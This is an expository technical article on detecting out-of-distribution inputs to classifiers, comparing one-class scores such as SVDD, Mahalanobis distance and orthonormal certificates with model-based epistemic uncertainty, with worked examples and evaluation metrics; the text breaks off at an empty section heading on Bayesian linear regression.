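# One-class scores and model-based epistemic uncertainty for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

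## Out-of-distribution inputs, detection scores and kinds of uncertainty

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. Most models return an answer for any input. For example, a skin-lesion classifier may receive a photograph with no lesion and will still name one (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023, *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*). Engineers therefore compute a score alongside each prediction, and when the score is high they discard the prediction or pass the case to a person.

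Two kinds of score are used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. A one-class score comes from a function fitted only to the training inputs, and it is low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. A model-based estimate of epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor, for instance from the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. It measures how far the prediction might be off because the model had too little data to learn from.

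Suppose a classifier is trained on sharp photographs of cats and dogs and can output only those two labels. The training set includes a representative share of rear views in which the animal could be either. The classifier then receives three new pictures: an aeroplane, a blurred cat, and one of these ambiguous rear views.

A one-class score should be high for the aeroplane. The classifier's own output may not reveal the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the classifier can confidently call the aeroplane a cat or a dog if the picture happens to contain features that separate the two. Ideally, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty would also be high, since nothing in the training data is relevant to aeroplanes. But neither label is right, so it is not obvious what error learning more about cats and dogs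 would correct.

The animal seen from behind is an ordinary member of the training distribution, so a one-class score should be low. The classifier should be undecided between the labels, but training on more rear views would not help it decide, so the epistemic estimate should be low too. For the blurred cat, a one-class score fitted to sharp photographs will probably rise. The epistemic estimate should also rise if the blur damages the prediction, but it should stay low if the network would still reliably answer "cat".

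### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training inputs, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. The two distributions can overlap, in which case no detector can avoid all errors. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed a strict one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if, for every share δ below 1, some region holds more than δ of its probability and practically none of the ID probability. Cars meet this definition when the ID dataset consists of animals. Li and colleagues use two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart, as an ID and OOD pair. This pair does not meet the definition, because any region that holds most of one curve's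 probability also holds some of the other's.

An unusual input can still be in-distribution. A rare breed of dog, for example, may lie in a low-density region of the training distribution, which makes it an outlier even though no shift has occurred.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines two kinds of shift. In a label-preserving shift, usually called covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not: $P_{train}(x) \neq P_{test}(x)$ but $P_{train}(y|x) = P_{test}(y|x)$. In an unseen-class shift, usually called semantic shift, the training and test labels do not overlap. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes and gives examples from driving. A bicycle is a new category for a system trained without bicycles, whereas night-time changes how familiar categories look. A change in the ratio of cats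 to dogs also alters the distribution, but *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sets such changes aside on the ground that they mostly reflect how people assembled or labelled the data.

Whether the blurred cat is OOD depends on the definition. By the definition above it is, because blurred photographs come from a different distribution than sharp ones. Zhang and colleagues reserve "OOD" for unseen classes, so they count it as ID. In their view, a blurry dog is still a dog, and the classifier should label it as one. Which usage is better depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a driving system still works after dark wants an alarm for familiar objects seen at night, which Zhang and colleagues would count as an error.

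Researchers also divide OOD inputs into near and far. For the cat-dog classifier, a fox would be near and an aeroplane far. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD data differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD data also differ visibly in style. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the near group in version 1.5 consists of other small photographs of objects, and the far group includes handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. This distinction fails for ImageNet, whose thousand classes leave no obvious sense in which a new class is far from all of them, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard for the detectors of 2023", and detectors' low scores on that group are not good evidence that similarity to the training data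 makes OOD inputs harder to detect.

### Features, logits and softmax

A neural classifier has two parts for present purposes. The feature extractor, which is everything up to the last layer, turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, its features. The output layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

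$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits for cat and dog are 5 and 2, the probability of cat is about 0.95. Logits of −10 and −13 give the same probability, because softmax keeps only the differences between them. The probabilities always add up to one, so even for the aeroplane, the classifier has to divide all the probability between cat and dog.

Feature-based detection methods measure how far the features of a new input lie from those of the training inputs. Logit-based methods use the network's outputs, and the simplest takes the largest softmax probability as a sign of familiarity. This baseline is not a one-class score, because it is not fitted to the inputs alone. It is not a measure of epistemic uncertainty either, because a probability near one half from a single network may reflect an ambiguous picture or a poorly learned region, with no way to tell which.

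A score $S(x)$ becomes a detector with the choice of a threshold $\lambda$. The detector flags $x$ as OOD if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. Some papers, including *ImageNet-OOD*, reverse the sign so that a high score means ID. The two conventions are equivalent, but mixing them up makes it easy to misread a plot.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a score ranks six pictures as follows, three of them ID and three OOD.

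| Picture | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | OOD | 0.9 |
| Animal seen from behind | ID | 0.8 |
| Horse | OOD | 0.7 |
| Fox | OOD | 0.5 |
| Sharp dog | ID | 0.2 |
| Sharp cat | ID | 0.1 |

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate (the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags) against the false-positive rate (the share of ID inputs that it flags) as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so we can compute it by counting the pairs in which the OOD input scores higher. The aeroplane scores higher than all three ID pictures, and the horse and the fox each score higher than two, which gives 7 of the 9 pairs, or 0.78. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

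The second common measure is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, written FPR@95. With only three OOD pictures, reaching 95% requires detecting all of them, so the threshold must drop to 0.5. The detector then also flags the animal seen from behind, which makes the false-positive rate 1/3.

Papers compute FPR@95 in different ways. The calculation above treats OOD as the positive class, as Zhang and colleagues do. Li and colleagues instead set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of the ID inputs, and report the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted. In the table, that threshold lies just above 0.8 and accepts both the horse and the fox, so the rate is 2/3, twice the earlier figure, even though the ranking is the same. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) takes ID as positive and reports as FNR@95 what others call FPR@95. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification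 of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that studies cite one another while switching between the two versions without saying so. AUROC does not depend on which class is positive, provided that the score is reversed along with the labels, so it is safer to compare across papers.

AUROC depends on what one counts as OOD. If we add a blurred cat with a score of 0.85 to the table, counting it as OOD raises AUROC to 0.83, while counting it as ID lowers AUROC to 0.67. The effect is large in practice. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and resampled pictures of known classes to the ID side of their ImageNet test, the near-OOD AUROC of the largest-softmax baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Most other detectors also lost more than ten points. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) offers a plausible reason: many detectors built to find new classes rely heavily on changes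 of style, which works well on far-OOD data but fails on a familiar object in an unfamiliar style.

A good AUROC also does not guarantee that a detector will work well in use, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a deployed system uses only one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrate this with ODIN, which sharpens the softmax signal by rescaling the logits and slightly altering the input. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 test images as out-of-distribution. It then missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small object photographs, but 50.9% of the house numbers in the SVHN dataset, even though its AUROC on SVHN was 89.9%.

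### Aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and regret

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, which more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right predictor, which more data could reduce. To make this exact one needs a loss $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$, the cost of predicting $\hat{y}$ when the truth is $y$. Write $p^*(y|x)$ for the true probabilities of the outcomes at $x$, $h^*(x)$ for the best prediction that anyone who knew them could make, and $H(x)$ for the prediction of the actual model. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that remains even for the best predictor:

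$$A(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*(y|x)}\,[\ell(h^*(x), y)]$$

Regret is the extra loss that the actual model incurs at that input:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*(y|x)}\,[\ell(H(x), y)] - A(x)$$

Nobody can compute the regret in ordinary use, since it requires the true probabilities. What a learner can do is keep a range of candidate truths $\theta$, weight each by its plausibility given the training data $D$, and average the regret that $H$ would have if each were correct. Franc and Paplhám (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, use this average as their measure of epistemic uncertainty:

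$$E(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta|D)}\,[R_\theta(x)]$$

The model then abstains wherever $E(x)$ exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. For a Bayesian predictor, which averages the predictions of all the candidates, $E(x)$ is the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown parameters under logarithmic loss, and the variance of the candidates' mean predictions under squared loss.

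The cat-dog classifier can have the same avoidable error, or regret, on two pictures with very different amounts of noise. Suppose that half of all animals seen from behind in this way are cats. Under the logarithmic loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label), the best predictor gives cat a probability of 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.69, which is the aleatoric part. A model that gives cat a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.20, so its regret is 0.51. The blurred cat is certainly a cat, so the aleatoric part is zero. If a model gives cat a probability of 0.6 for that picture, its loss is 0.51, all of which is regret.

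The choice of loss also matters. If the loss counts only wrong labels, the overconfident answer of 0.9 does not increase it, because either guess is wrong half the time. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that the estimated epistemic uncertainty under this loss is zero when all the candidates agree on the most likely class, however much their probabilities differ.

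Franc and Paplhám's running example shows that noise can be low where uncertainty about the model is high. They fit a straight line to ten points whose inputs cluster around zero, with a noise variance of $0.1 + 0.04(x+8)^2$. At $x = 0$, in the middle of the data, the noise variance is 2.66. At $x = -8$ it is only 0.1, but the training points are far away, so the line's height there is uncertain. More data would reduce the uncertainty about the line everywhere but would not change the noise.

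Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, measure the regret of real networks against repeated human labels. This regret includes error from networks that are too simple for the task or badly optimised. More data alone would not remove all of that error, so measured regret covers somewhat more than "error for lack of data".

One-class scores measure how unlike the training inputs an input is, while epistemic estimates measure how wrong the model might be on that input because it lacks knowledge. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best possible score for one is not the best for the other, although models do tend to make errors far from their training data. If a network still labels a blurred cat correctly, the image is unfamiliar but the network's lack of knowledge adds little error. A hairless cat that looks much like the small dogs in the training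 set may be close to familiar images and still get the wrong label, an error that a few more examples would have corrected.

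## How one-class scores are built

Every one-class score relies on an estimate of where the training inputs lie. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) describes the target of this estimate as a density level set. The level set $C_\alpha$ is the smallest region that holds at least $1-\alpha$ of the training distribution's probability. For a standard normal distribution and $\alpha = 0.05$, it is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. A detector accepts inputs inside the region and flags those outside.

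An engineer can estimate the density everywhere and derive the region from it. The resulting density score also ranks ID inputs among themselves, so a common tabby scores lower than a rare breed of cat. An engineer who needs only the region can estimate its boundary directly. The resulting support-estimating score separates inputs inside the region from those outside, but usually gives little information about which inputs inside it are more typical. Estimating the full density takes more data because it amounts to finding the level set for every $\alpha$.

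Most one-class scores use either the raw input or the features of a trained network. Below, $\phi(x)$ is the representation a given method uses.

### Support vector methods

Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest ball that encloses most of the training points. With centre $c$ and radius $R$, it solves

$$\min_{R,c}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\, \lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2 - R^2\right)$$

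and the score is $S(x) = \lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2 - R^2$, which is positive outside the ball. The first term keeps the ball small, and the second adds a cost for each training point left outside. A point inside costs nothing wherever it lies, so the fit has no reason to rank the points there.

The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. According to the survey *One-Class Classification* (2021), $\nu$ is an upper limit on the share of training points outside the ball and a lower limit on the share outside or on its surface. With 1,000 photographs and $\nu = 0.05$, at most 50 fall outside. This tolerance is useful if the training set contains a few blank or mislabelled pictures.

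Ruff and colleagues derive the preference for a small ball from the assumption that anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere in the input space, so a smaller ball misses fewer of them. This assumption fits photographs poorly, since an unseen animal looks much more like a cat than like random pixels.

The one-class support vector machine uses a plane in place of a ball. Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, looked for a function that is positive on the region containing the data and negative elsewhere. The method separates the training points from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

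$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{with}\quad \langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle \geq \rho - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \geq 0$$

Here $w$ and $\rho$ fix the direction and position of the plane, and $\xi_i$ measures how far point $i$ falls on the wrong side. The score is $S(x) = \rho - \langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$, with the sign reversed so that a high score means an unfamiliar input.

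In practice the features are implicit. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a similarity function that equals the inner product of two feature vectors, so the computer never has to calculate the vectors themselves. The score becomes a weighted sum of similarities to training points:

$$S(x) = \rho - \sum_i a_i\, k(x_i,x)$$

Only points on or beyond the boundary have a non-zero weight $a_i$. With the usual Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x') = e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$, every input has similarity 1 to itself, so all feature vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1. A plane and a ball cut the same kind of cap from that sphere, so the one-class support vector machine and SVDD are equivalent for this kernel.

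A support-estimating score differs from a density score partly in degree. The weights $a_i$ add up to 1, and none can exceed $1/(\nu n)$. At $\nu = 1$ they must all equal $1/n$, so the sum becomes a standard density estimate. When $\nu$ is small, most weights are zero, and the function mainly describes the edge of the data.

Ruff and colleagues apply the one-class support vector machine to 3,772 thyroid records with six measurements each. They assume about 12% of people are at risk of thyroid dysfunction and set $\nu$ to 0.15, accepting extra false alarms to miss fewer patients. They then choose the kernel width $\gamma$ by its AUROC on a validation set that includes nine known anomalies, so a method fitted without anomalies may still need a few of them for tuning. The best AUROC is only 83.9%, which they take as a sign that they should first have scaled the measurements to similar ranges,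 since otherwise the one with the widest range dominates the distances.

### Deep SVDD and hypersphere collapse

Kernels work less well on photographs, where distances between pixels say little about content. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, therefore introduced Deep SVDD, in which a neural network learns the features. One version learns a radius as above. A simpler version, for training sets with few anomalies, pulls every training point towards a fixed centre:

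$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{l}\lVert W^l\rVert_F^2$$

The $W^l$ are the weights of the network's layers, and the second term, weight decay, keeps them small. The score $S(x) = \lVert\phi(x;W)-c\rVert^2$ is support-estimating because fitting the network pushes it towards zero on every training input, common or rare.

The objective has a trivial solution known as hypersphere collapse. In a single-layer network, $\phi(x) = Wx + b$, setting $W = 0$ and $b = c$ maps every input to the centre $c$. The loss is then zero, its lowest possible value, but cats, dogs and aeroplanes all score zero, so no threshold can separate them.

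Three constraints block this solution:

- **No bias terms.** Without $b$, setting all weights to zero produces an output of zero, whatever the input.
- **A fixed centre away from that output.** *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) points out that if $c$ equals the output of the all-zero network, the collapsed solution is still optimal. If training could move $c$, it could bring the centre to that output.
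- **No bounded activations.** A sigmoid unit cannot output more than 1. If one of its inputs is positive for every training image, a large weight on that input pushes the unit close to 1 for all of them. The next layer then receives a nearly constant number, which can serve as a bias. The ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, has no upper limit and does not saturate this way.

With all three in place, the network cannot be constant on every possible input. If it uses ReLU units and has no biases, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the output, so a photograph and its brighter copy cannot both be mapped to the same non-zero centre. But the network might still be almost constant on the photographs that matter. For example, if they all have a white margin, a margin pixel always has the same value and can act as the missing bias. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026)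 still lists collapse among the defects of the original Deep SVDD, on the grounds that a sufficiently powerful network may map all samples to one point.

Later work changed the objective to penalise collapse. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) assigns random labels to the training inputs several times and trains the network to predict them from its features, alongside the usual loss. A collapsed network would fail at this because it could not tell the inputs apart, so the method can allow biases and bounded activations again. Ruff and colleagues' review lists other remedies, such as penalising low variance in the features, training on some examples of anomalies, or using fixed features from an existing network, as orthonormal certificates do.

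### Distances and densities

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $\phi(x)$ to the $k$-th closest training feature. It needs no training beyond storing the features. The $k$-th neighbour is close where training inputs are dense, so this is a density score. With $k = 1$, each training point is its own nearest neighbour and scores exactly zero, although new ID inputs still receive different scores.

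In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) turn the idea into a rule for ImageNet classifiers, accepting an answer only if at least $N$ training images lie within a distance $L$ of the new image, measured by the angle between feature vectors. They use labelled images to choose the $N$ and $L$ that make the accepted answers as accurate as possible. The rule therefore depends on those labels, although the neighbour distances do not.

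A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each training point and adds the bumps up. Up to a constant, its score is

$$S(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}\right)$$

The closest training points contribute most of the sum. Ruff and colleagues show that the score is a softened minimum over squared distances, so it is closely related to the nearest-neighbour score. Its main weakness is that the data needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

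A cheaper option is to assume a shape for the density. Fitting one Gaussian to the training features and taking the negative log-density gives the same ranking as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance from the mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. The class-conditional version, common in OOD detection, uses a separate mean $\mu_j$ for each class and usually one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all of them:

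$$S(x) = \min_j\; (\phi(x)-\mu_j)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_j)$$

The separate means make a large difference when the classes are far apart. Suppose half the training images are cats with features centred at (−5, 0), half are dogs centred at (5, 0), and each class has variance 1 in both directions. A single Gaussian fitted to all the images has mean (0, 0) and variance 26 along the first axis. An image halfway between the classes, where there are almost no training images, scores 0, while an image at the centre of the cats scores 25/26, or about 0.96. Under the single Gaussian, the midpoint therefore counts as more familiar than a typical cat. The class-conditional score is 25 at the midpoint and 0 at the centre of the cats.

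This correction uses labels, because computing a mean for each class requires knowing which images belong to it. Class-conditional Mahalanobis distance is therefore only loosely a one-class score. Kazanskii and Kasianov note that it is also sensitive to the number of features and to errors in the estimated covariance.

Deep density models drop the assumption of a fixed shape. A normalizing flow, for example, is an invertible network $f$ that transforms the data into a simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian with density $p_z$. The density of any input then follows exactly from the change-of-variables formula,

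$$p(x) = p_z(f(x))\,\left|\det J_f(x)\right|$$

where the determinant of the derivative matrix $J_f$ accounts for how much $f$ stretches or compresses space around $x$. The score is $-\log p(x)$. An exact density under the model is not necessarily a good guide to familiarity, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns that raw likelihoods can rank OOD images wrongly because they depend heavily on low-level statistics.

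### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $e$, which compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder $d$, which rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimises the average squared error on the training inputs, and the same error serves as the score:

$$S(x) = \lVert x - d(e(x))\rVert^2$$

Without any restriction, the network could copy its input perfectly, and the score would be zero everywhere. A code with far fewer numbers than the input prevents this by forcing the network to rely on regularities in the training data, such as the usual shapes of cats and dogs. Sending every input to the same code is a poor solution because the decoder would then produce the same picture each time, at best the average of the training images. Autoencoders are therefore less prone to collapse than Deep SVDD. But an unfamiliar input that shares the learned regularities can be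 rebuilt well and so score low.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the linear case. It finds the directions in which the data vary most, keeps the first few and discards the rest. The reconstruction error is the squared length of the part of the input that lies along the discarded directions.

Reconstruction error has a support-estimating objective, because training pushes the error towards zero on all training inputs. But the errors that remain after training differ between ID inputs, and in some models they track the density. The table sorts the constructions by their training objectives.

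| Construction | Aim of the fit | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | Plane between most training points and the origin | Support-estimating |
| SVDD | Small ball around most training points | Support-estimating |
| Deep SVDD | All training inputs close to one centre | Support-estimating |
| Autoencoder, PCA | Small error on all training inputs | Support-estimating, with some ranking of ID inputs |
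| Nearest neighbour | None (stored training features) | Density |
| Mahalanobis distance | Gaussian for the data or for each class | Density |
| Kernel estimate, normalizing flow | Density of the training inputs | Density |

### Orthonormal certificates

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, use a thought experiment to arrive at a support-estimating score. It starts with two classifiers that both output 0 for cats and dogs, but one outputs 1 for aeroplanes and the other outputs 1 for horses. They may disagree about almost everything else. The thought experiment then extends this pair to a collection with one such classifier for each possible negative class. All of them should output 0 on a new picture of a cat, and at least some should output a value well above 0 on a picture of anything other than a cat or dog.

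These classifiers all output zero on the training data. An engineer with no OOD examples cannot train them, but can train other functions that also output zero on that data. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz call such functions certificates.

The functions have to be simple for this to work. A flexible enough function can be 0 on every training photograph and 1 on a new photograph of an ordinary cat, so a collection of all possible functions would flag everything new. In the main version of the method, each certificate is a linear function of the features from a network already trained for another task.

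The fit starts by passing the $n$ training inputs through that network and storing their features, each a list of $h$ numbers. The certificates are the $k$ columns of a matrix $C$ with $h$ rows, and training solves

$$\hat{C} \in \arg\min_{C}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_c\left(C^\top\phi(x_i),\,0\right) + \beta\,\lVert C^\top C - I_k\rVert$$

where $I_k$ is the identity matrix. The loss $\ell_c$ measures how far the certificates' outputs are from zero. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz suggest using the same loss with which the original network was trained.

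The first term alone has a trivial solution at $C = 0$, the counterpart of hypersphere collapse. The second term, a penalty weighted by $\beta$, removes this solution. The diagonal of $C^\top C$ contains the squared lengths of the certificates, and the other entries contain their inner products, so the matrix equals the identity only if every certificate has length 1 and all of them are at right angles to each other. The length requirement excludes the zero solution, and the right angles prevent the method from learning the same certificate $k$ times. Removing the penalty lowered AUROC on all four datasets in the paper's tests.

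For a new input $x$, the score is the squared norm of the certificates' outputs:

$$u(x) = \lVert C^\top\phi(x)\rVert^2$$

The threshold is a high percentile of this score on ID data. At the 95th percentile, for example, the detector flags about 5% of ID inputs. Computing the percentile on held-out ID images is safer than computing it on the training images, because training has already pushed the training images' scores towards zero.

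Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz present $u(x)$ as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but it is built as a one-class score, because fitting $C$ uses neither the labels nor the network's predictions. They also relate $u(x)$ to the nearest-neighbour distance. Expanding the square shows that the squared distance to the nearest training feature equals $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2$ plus the smallest of $n$ linear functions of $\phi(x)$, one for each training point. Certificates replace those $n$ fixed functions with a smaller number of learned ones.

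### Why certificates find the least-variant directions

With squared error as the loss, we can work out what linear certificates learn. Suppose that the features have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and take a single certificate $v$ of length 1. Its average squared output on the training data is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v^\top\phi(x_i)\right)^2 = v^\top\Sigma v$$

which is the variance of the features along $v$. Let $\sigma_1^2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_h^2$ be the variances along the principal directions of the data, and let $b_1,\dots,b_h$ be the components of $v$ in those directions. Then

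$$v^\top\Sigma v = \sum_j b_j^2\,\sigma_j^2, \qquad \sum_j b_j^2 = 1$$

This is a weighted average of the variances, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest variance. For a second certificate orthogonal to the first, the best choice puts all the weight on the next smallest variance, and so on. Together the $k$ certificates span the $k$ directions in which the training features vary least. The score therefore equals the reconstruction error of a PCA that keeps the other $h-k$ directions.

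The penalty has to be strong enough for this result to hold. With one certificate of length $r$ along the least-variant direction, the objective is $r^2\sigma_h^2 + \beta\,|r^2-1|$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\sigma_h^2$, the minimum is exactly at $r = 1$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the minimum is at $r = 0$, so the certificate collapses.

Suppose the features are two independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.01. A single trained certificate aligns with the second axis, so the score is the square of the second number. ID inputs score 0.01 on average, and 99% of them score below 0.07. The table compares this score with the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

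| Features | Certificate score | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ID inputs | 0.01 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 900 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 2.25 |
| (30, 0) | 0 | 225 |

A shift of 3 along the second axis is 30 standard deviations, and it raises the certificate score to 900 times its ID average. The same shift along the first axis leaves the score at 0, which is lower than the score of practically every ID input. An input there is not very suspicious, because 3 is only 1.5 standard deviations on that axis and about 13% of ID inputs lie at least as far out. The Mahalanobis distance barely increases either. But the certificate score is still 0 at (30, 0), which is 15 standard deviations from the mean, because the certificate is at right angles to the first axis and doesn't measure changes along it.

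The certificate can miss a whole group of OOD inputs. If the OOD features have the same spread as the ID features but are centred at (3, 0), the certificate scores of the two groups have the same distribution, so AUROC is 0.5. Scoring inputs by the absolute value of the first feature instead would give an AUROC of about 0.75.

Adding a second certificate makes the score respond to the first axis, but the score can then miss unusual inputs on the second. Any two certificates at right angles in a two-dimensional space give the score $\phi_1^2+\phi_2^2$, whose ID average is 4.01. An input at (0, 0.5) scores only 0.25, even though it is five standard deviations out on the second axis. The number of certificates must therefore stay below the number of features, or the score is just the squared length of the feature vector. Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem by dividing the squared deviation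 in each direction by the variance in that direction, but dividing by a very small estimated variance also magnifies any error in the estimate.

### Which shifts certificates can detect

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's theorem assumes Gaussian features, with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$ for ID inputs and mean $\mu'$ and covariance $\Sigma'$ for OOD inputs. The certificates are the $k$ directions of least variance under $\Sigma$. For each group, the theorem bounds the probability that the score exceeds the group's average by more than $t$. From these bounds, they conclude that certificates can separate two distributions if their null spaces differ enough. A null space is the set of directions in which the data do not vary, or in practice hardly vary.

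The average scores show what this condition means. For ID inputs the average is the sum of the $k$ smallest variances. For OOD inputs it is

$$\mathbb{E}[u(x')] = \lVert C^\top\mu'\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}(C^\top\Sigma' C)$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the OOD variances along the certificates. The average rises if the OOD data are displaced along the certificates' directions or spread out more along them. The group centred at (3, 0) does neither.

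The theorem's first bound is incorrect as printed. By this bound, the probability that an ID score exceeds its average by $t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/(2\Gamma)}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest variance along any certificate. For a single certificate with variance 1 and $t = 3$, the bound is 1.1%, but the true probability is 4.6%. The proof assumes that the slope of the squared norm is bounded, but the slope grows with distance from zero. This error doesn't affect the comparison of averages, but the percentile of observed ID scores is more reliable than the bound for setting a threshold.

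Scores other than certificates also have blind spots of this sort. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that if different inputs can share the same value of a score, there are distributions other than the ID one that produce the same distribution of scores, and no threshold can detect them. In the two-dimensional example, discarding all ID inputs whose first feature is negative halves the region that the data occupy but leaves the distribution of Mahalanobis distances unchanged.

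### Labels hidden in the features

Certificates are fitted without labels, but the network that supplies their features was usually trained with them. Suppose one network is trained to tell cats from dogs, and another is trained on the same photographs to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Certificates fitted to the two sets of features will generally give different scores to the same new picture. The second network might produce similar features for a horse in a field and a dog in a field, because the animal is irrelevant to its labels. If training has removed a property from the features, a score built on them cannot detect a change in that property.

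Labels also affect which directions the certificates select. Training a classifier pushes the classes apart, so the directions that separate them tend to have high variance. Squared-error certificates leave out high-variance directions, so an unfamiliar animal whose features look like those of an exaggerated dog could receive a low score, much like the input at (30, 0).

The choice of features can matter a lot, as Kazanskii and Kasianov's results show. Their neighbour rule raises a classifier's accuracy by withholding doubtful answers, and they report the share of the possible gain it achieves, from 0 to 1. For the classifier ResNet-50, on the images used for tuning, the rule scored 0.21 with features from MobileNet-V2, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, and 0.38 with features from a small version of DINO, which was trained on ImageNet without labels. The two networks also differ in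 architecture, so labels may not be the cause. Labels can also help. Ruff and colleagues cite evidence that information about the training classes improves the detection of unseen ones.

Deep SVDD trained from scratch on pixels uses no labels. When certificates, nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance are applied to a classifier's features, only the last step is fitted to training inputs alone, because the classifier was trained with labels. Comparing such a score with an ensemble of classifiers therefore compares two methods that both use labels.

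## Why a one-class score can be flat across the training data

Suppose the cat-dog classifier's training set contains 1,000 tabbies and 10 hairless cats. Ten examples are too few for the classifier to reliably separate hairless cats from small dogs, so an epistemic estimate should be higher for a new hairless cat than for a new tabby. A one-class score, however, may be close to zero for both. This flatness has three possible causes: the objective used to fit the score, the directions in feature space that the score measures, and the absence of labels.

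Support-estimating scores are flat because fitting pushes them towards the same value for tabbies and hairless cats alike. This takes time, because rare inputs contribute little to the average loss. For example, a linear function might start with a weight of 1 on each of two features and be trained to output 0 on 1,000 inputs that have only the first feature and 10 that have only the second. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent brings the output on the common inputs almost to 0 within 100 steps, while the output on the rare ones is still 0.82. After 2,000 steps, the output on the rare inputs has fallen to 0.02. A support-estimating score from a short training run can therefore still reflect how common an input is.

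A score can also be flat because it measures only some directions. Certificates leave out the high-variance directions, which contain most of the differences between training images, such as breed or pose. This helps detect unfamiliar inputs if they differ from the training data in the remaining directions. Li and colleagues argue that only a few feature dimensions are useful for detecting OOD inputs, and that a model typically cannot identify them without OOD examples. Choosing the low-variance directions is a guess about which dimensions are useful.

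The third cause also affects scores that are not constant. A score fitted to inputs alone does not depend on how many of those inputs had labels, or on how hard the labels were to learn. Suppose an engineer collects 1,000 indoor and 1,000 outdoor photographs of pets, and labels all the indoor ones but only 10 of the outdoor ones. A classifier trained on these labels has 100 times as many examples of pets indoors as outdoors. A density score fitted to all 2,000 photographs may vary a good deal between photographs, but none of that variation comes from the missing labels.

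### The link to Bayesian linear regression

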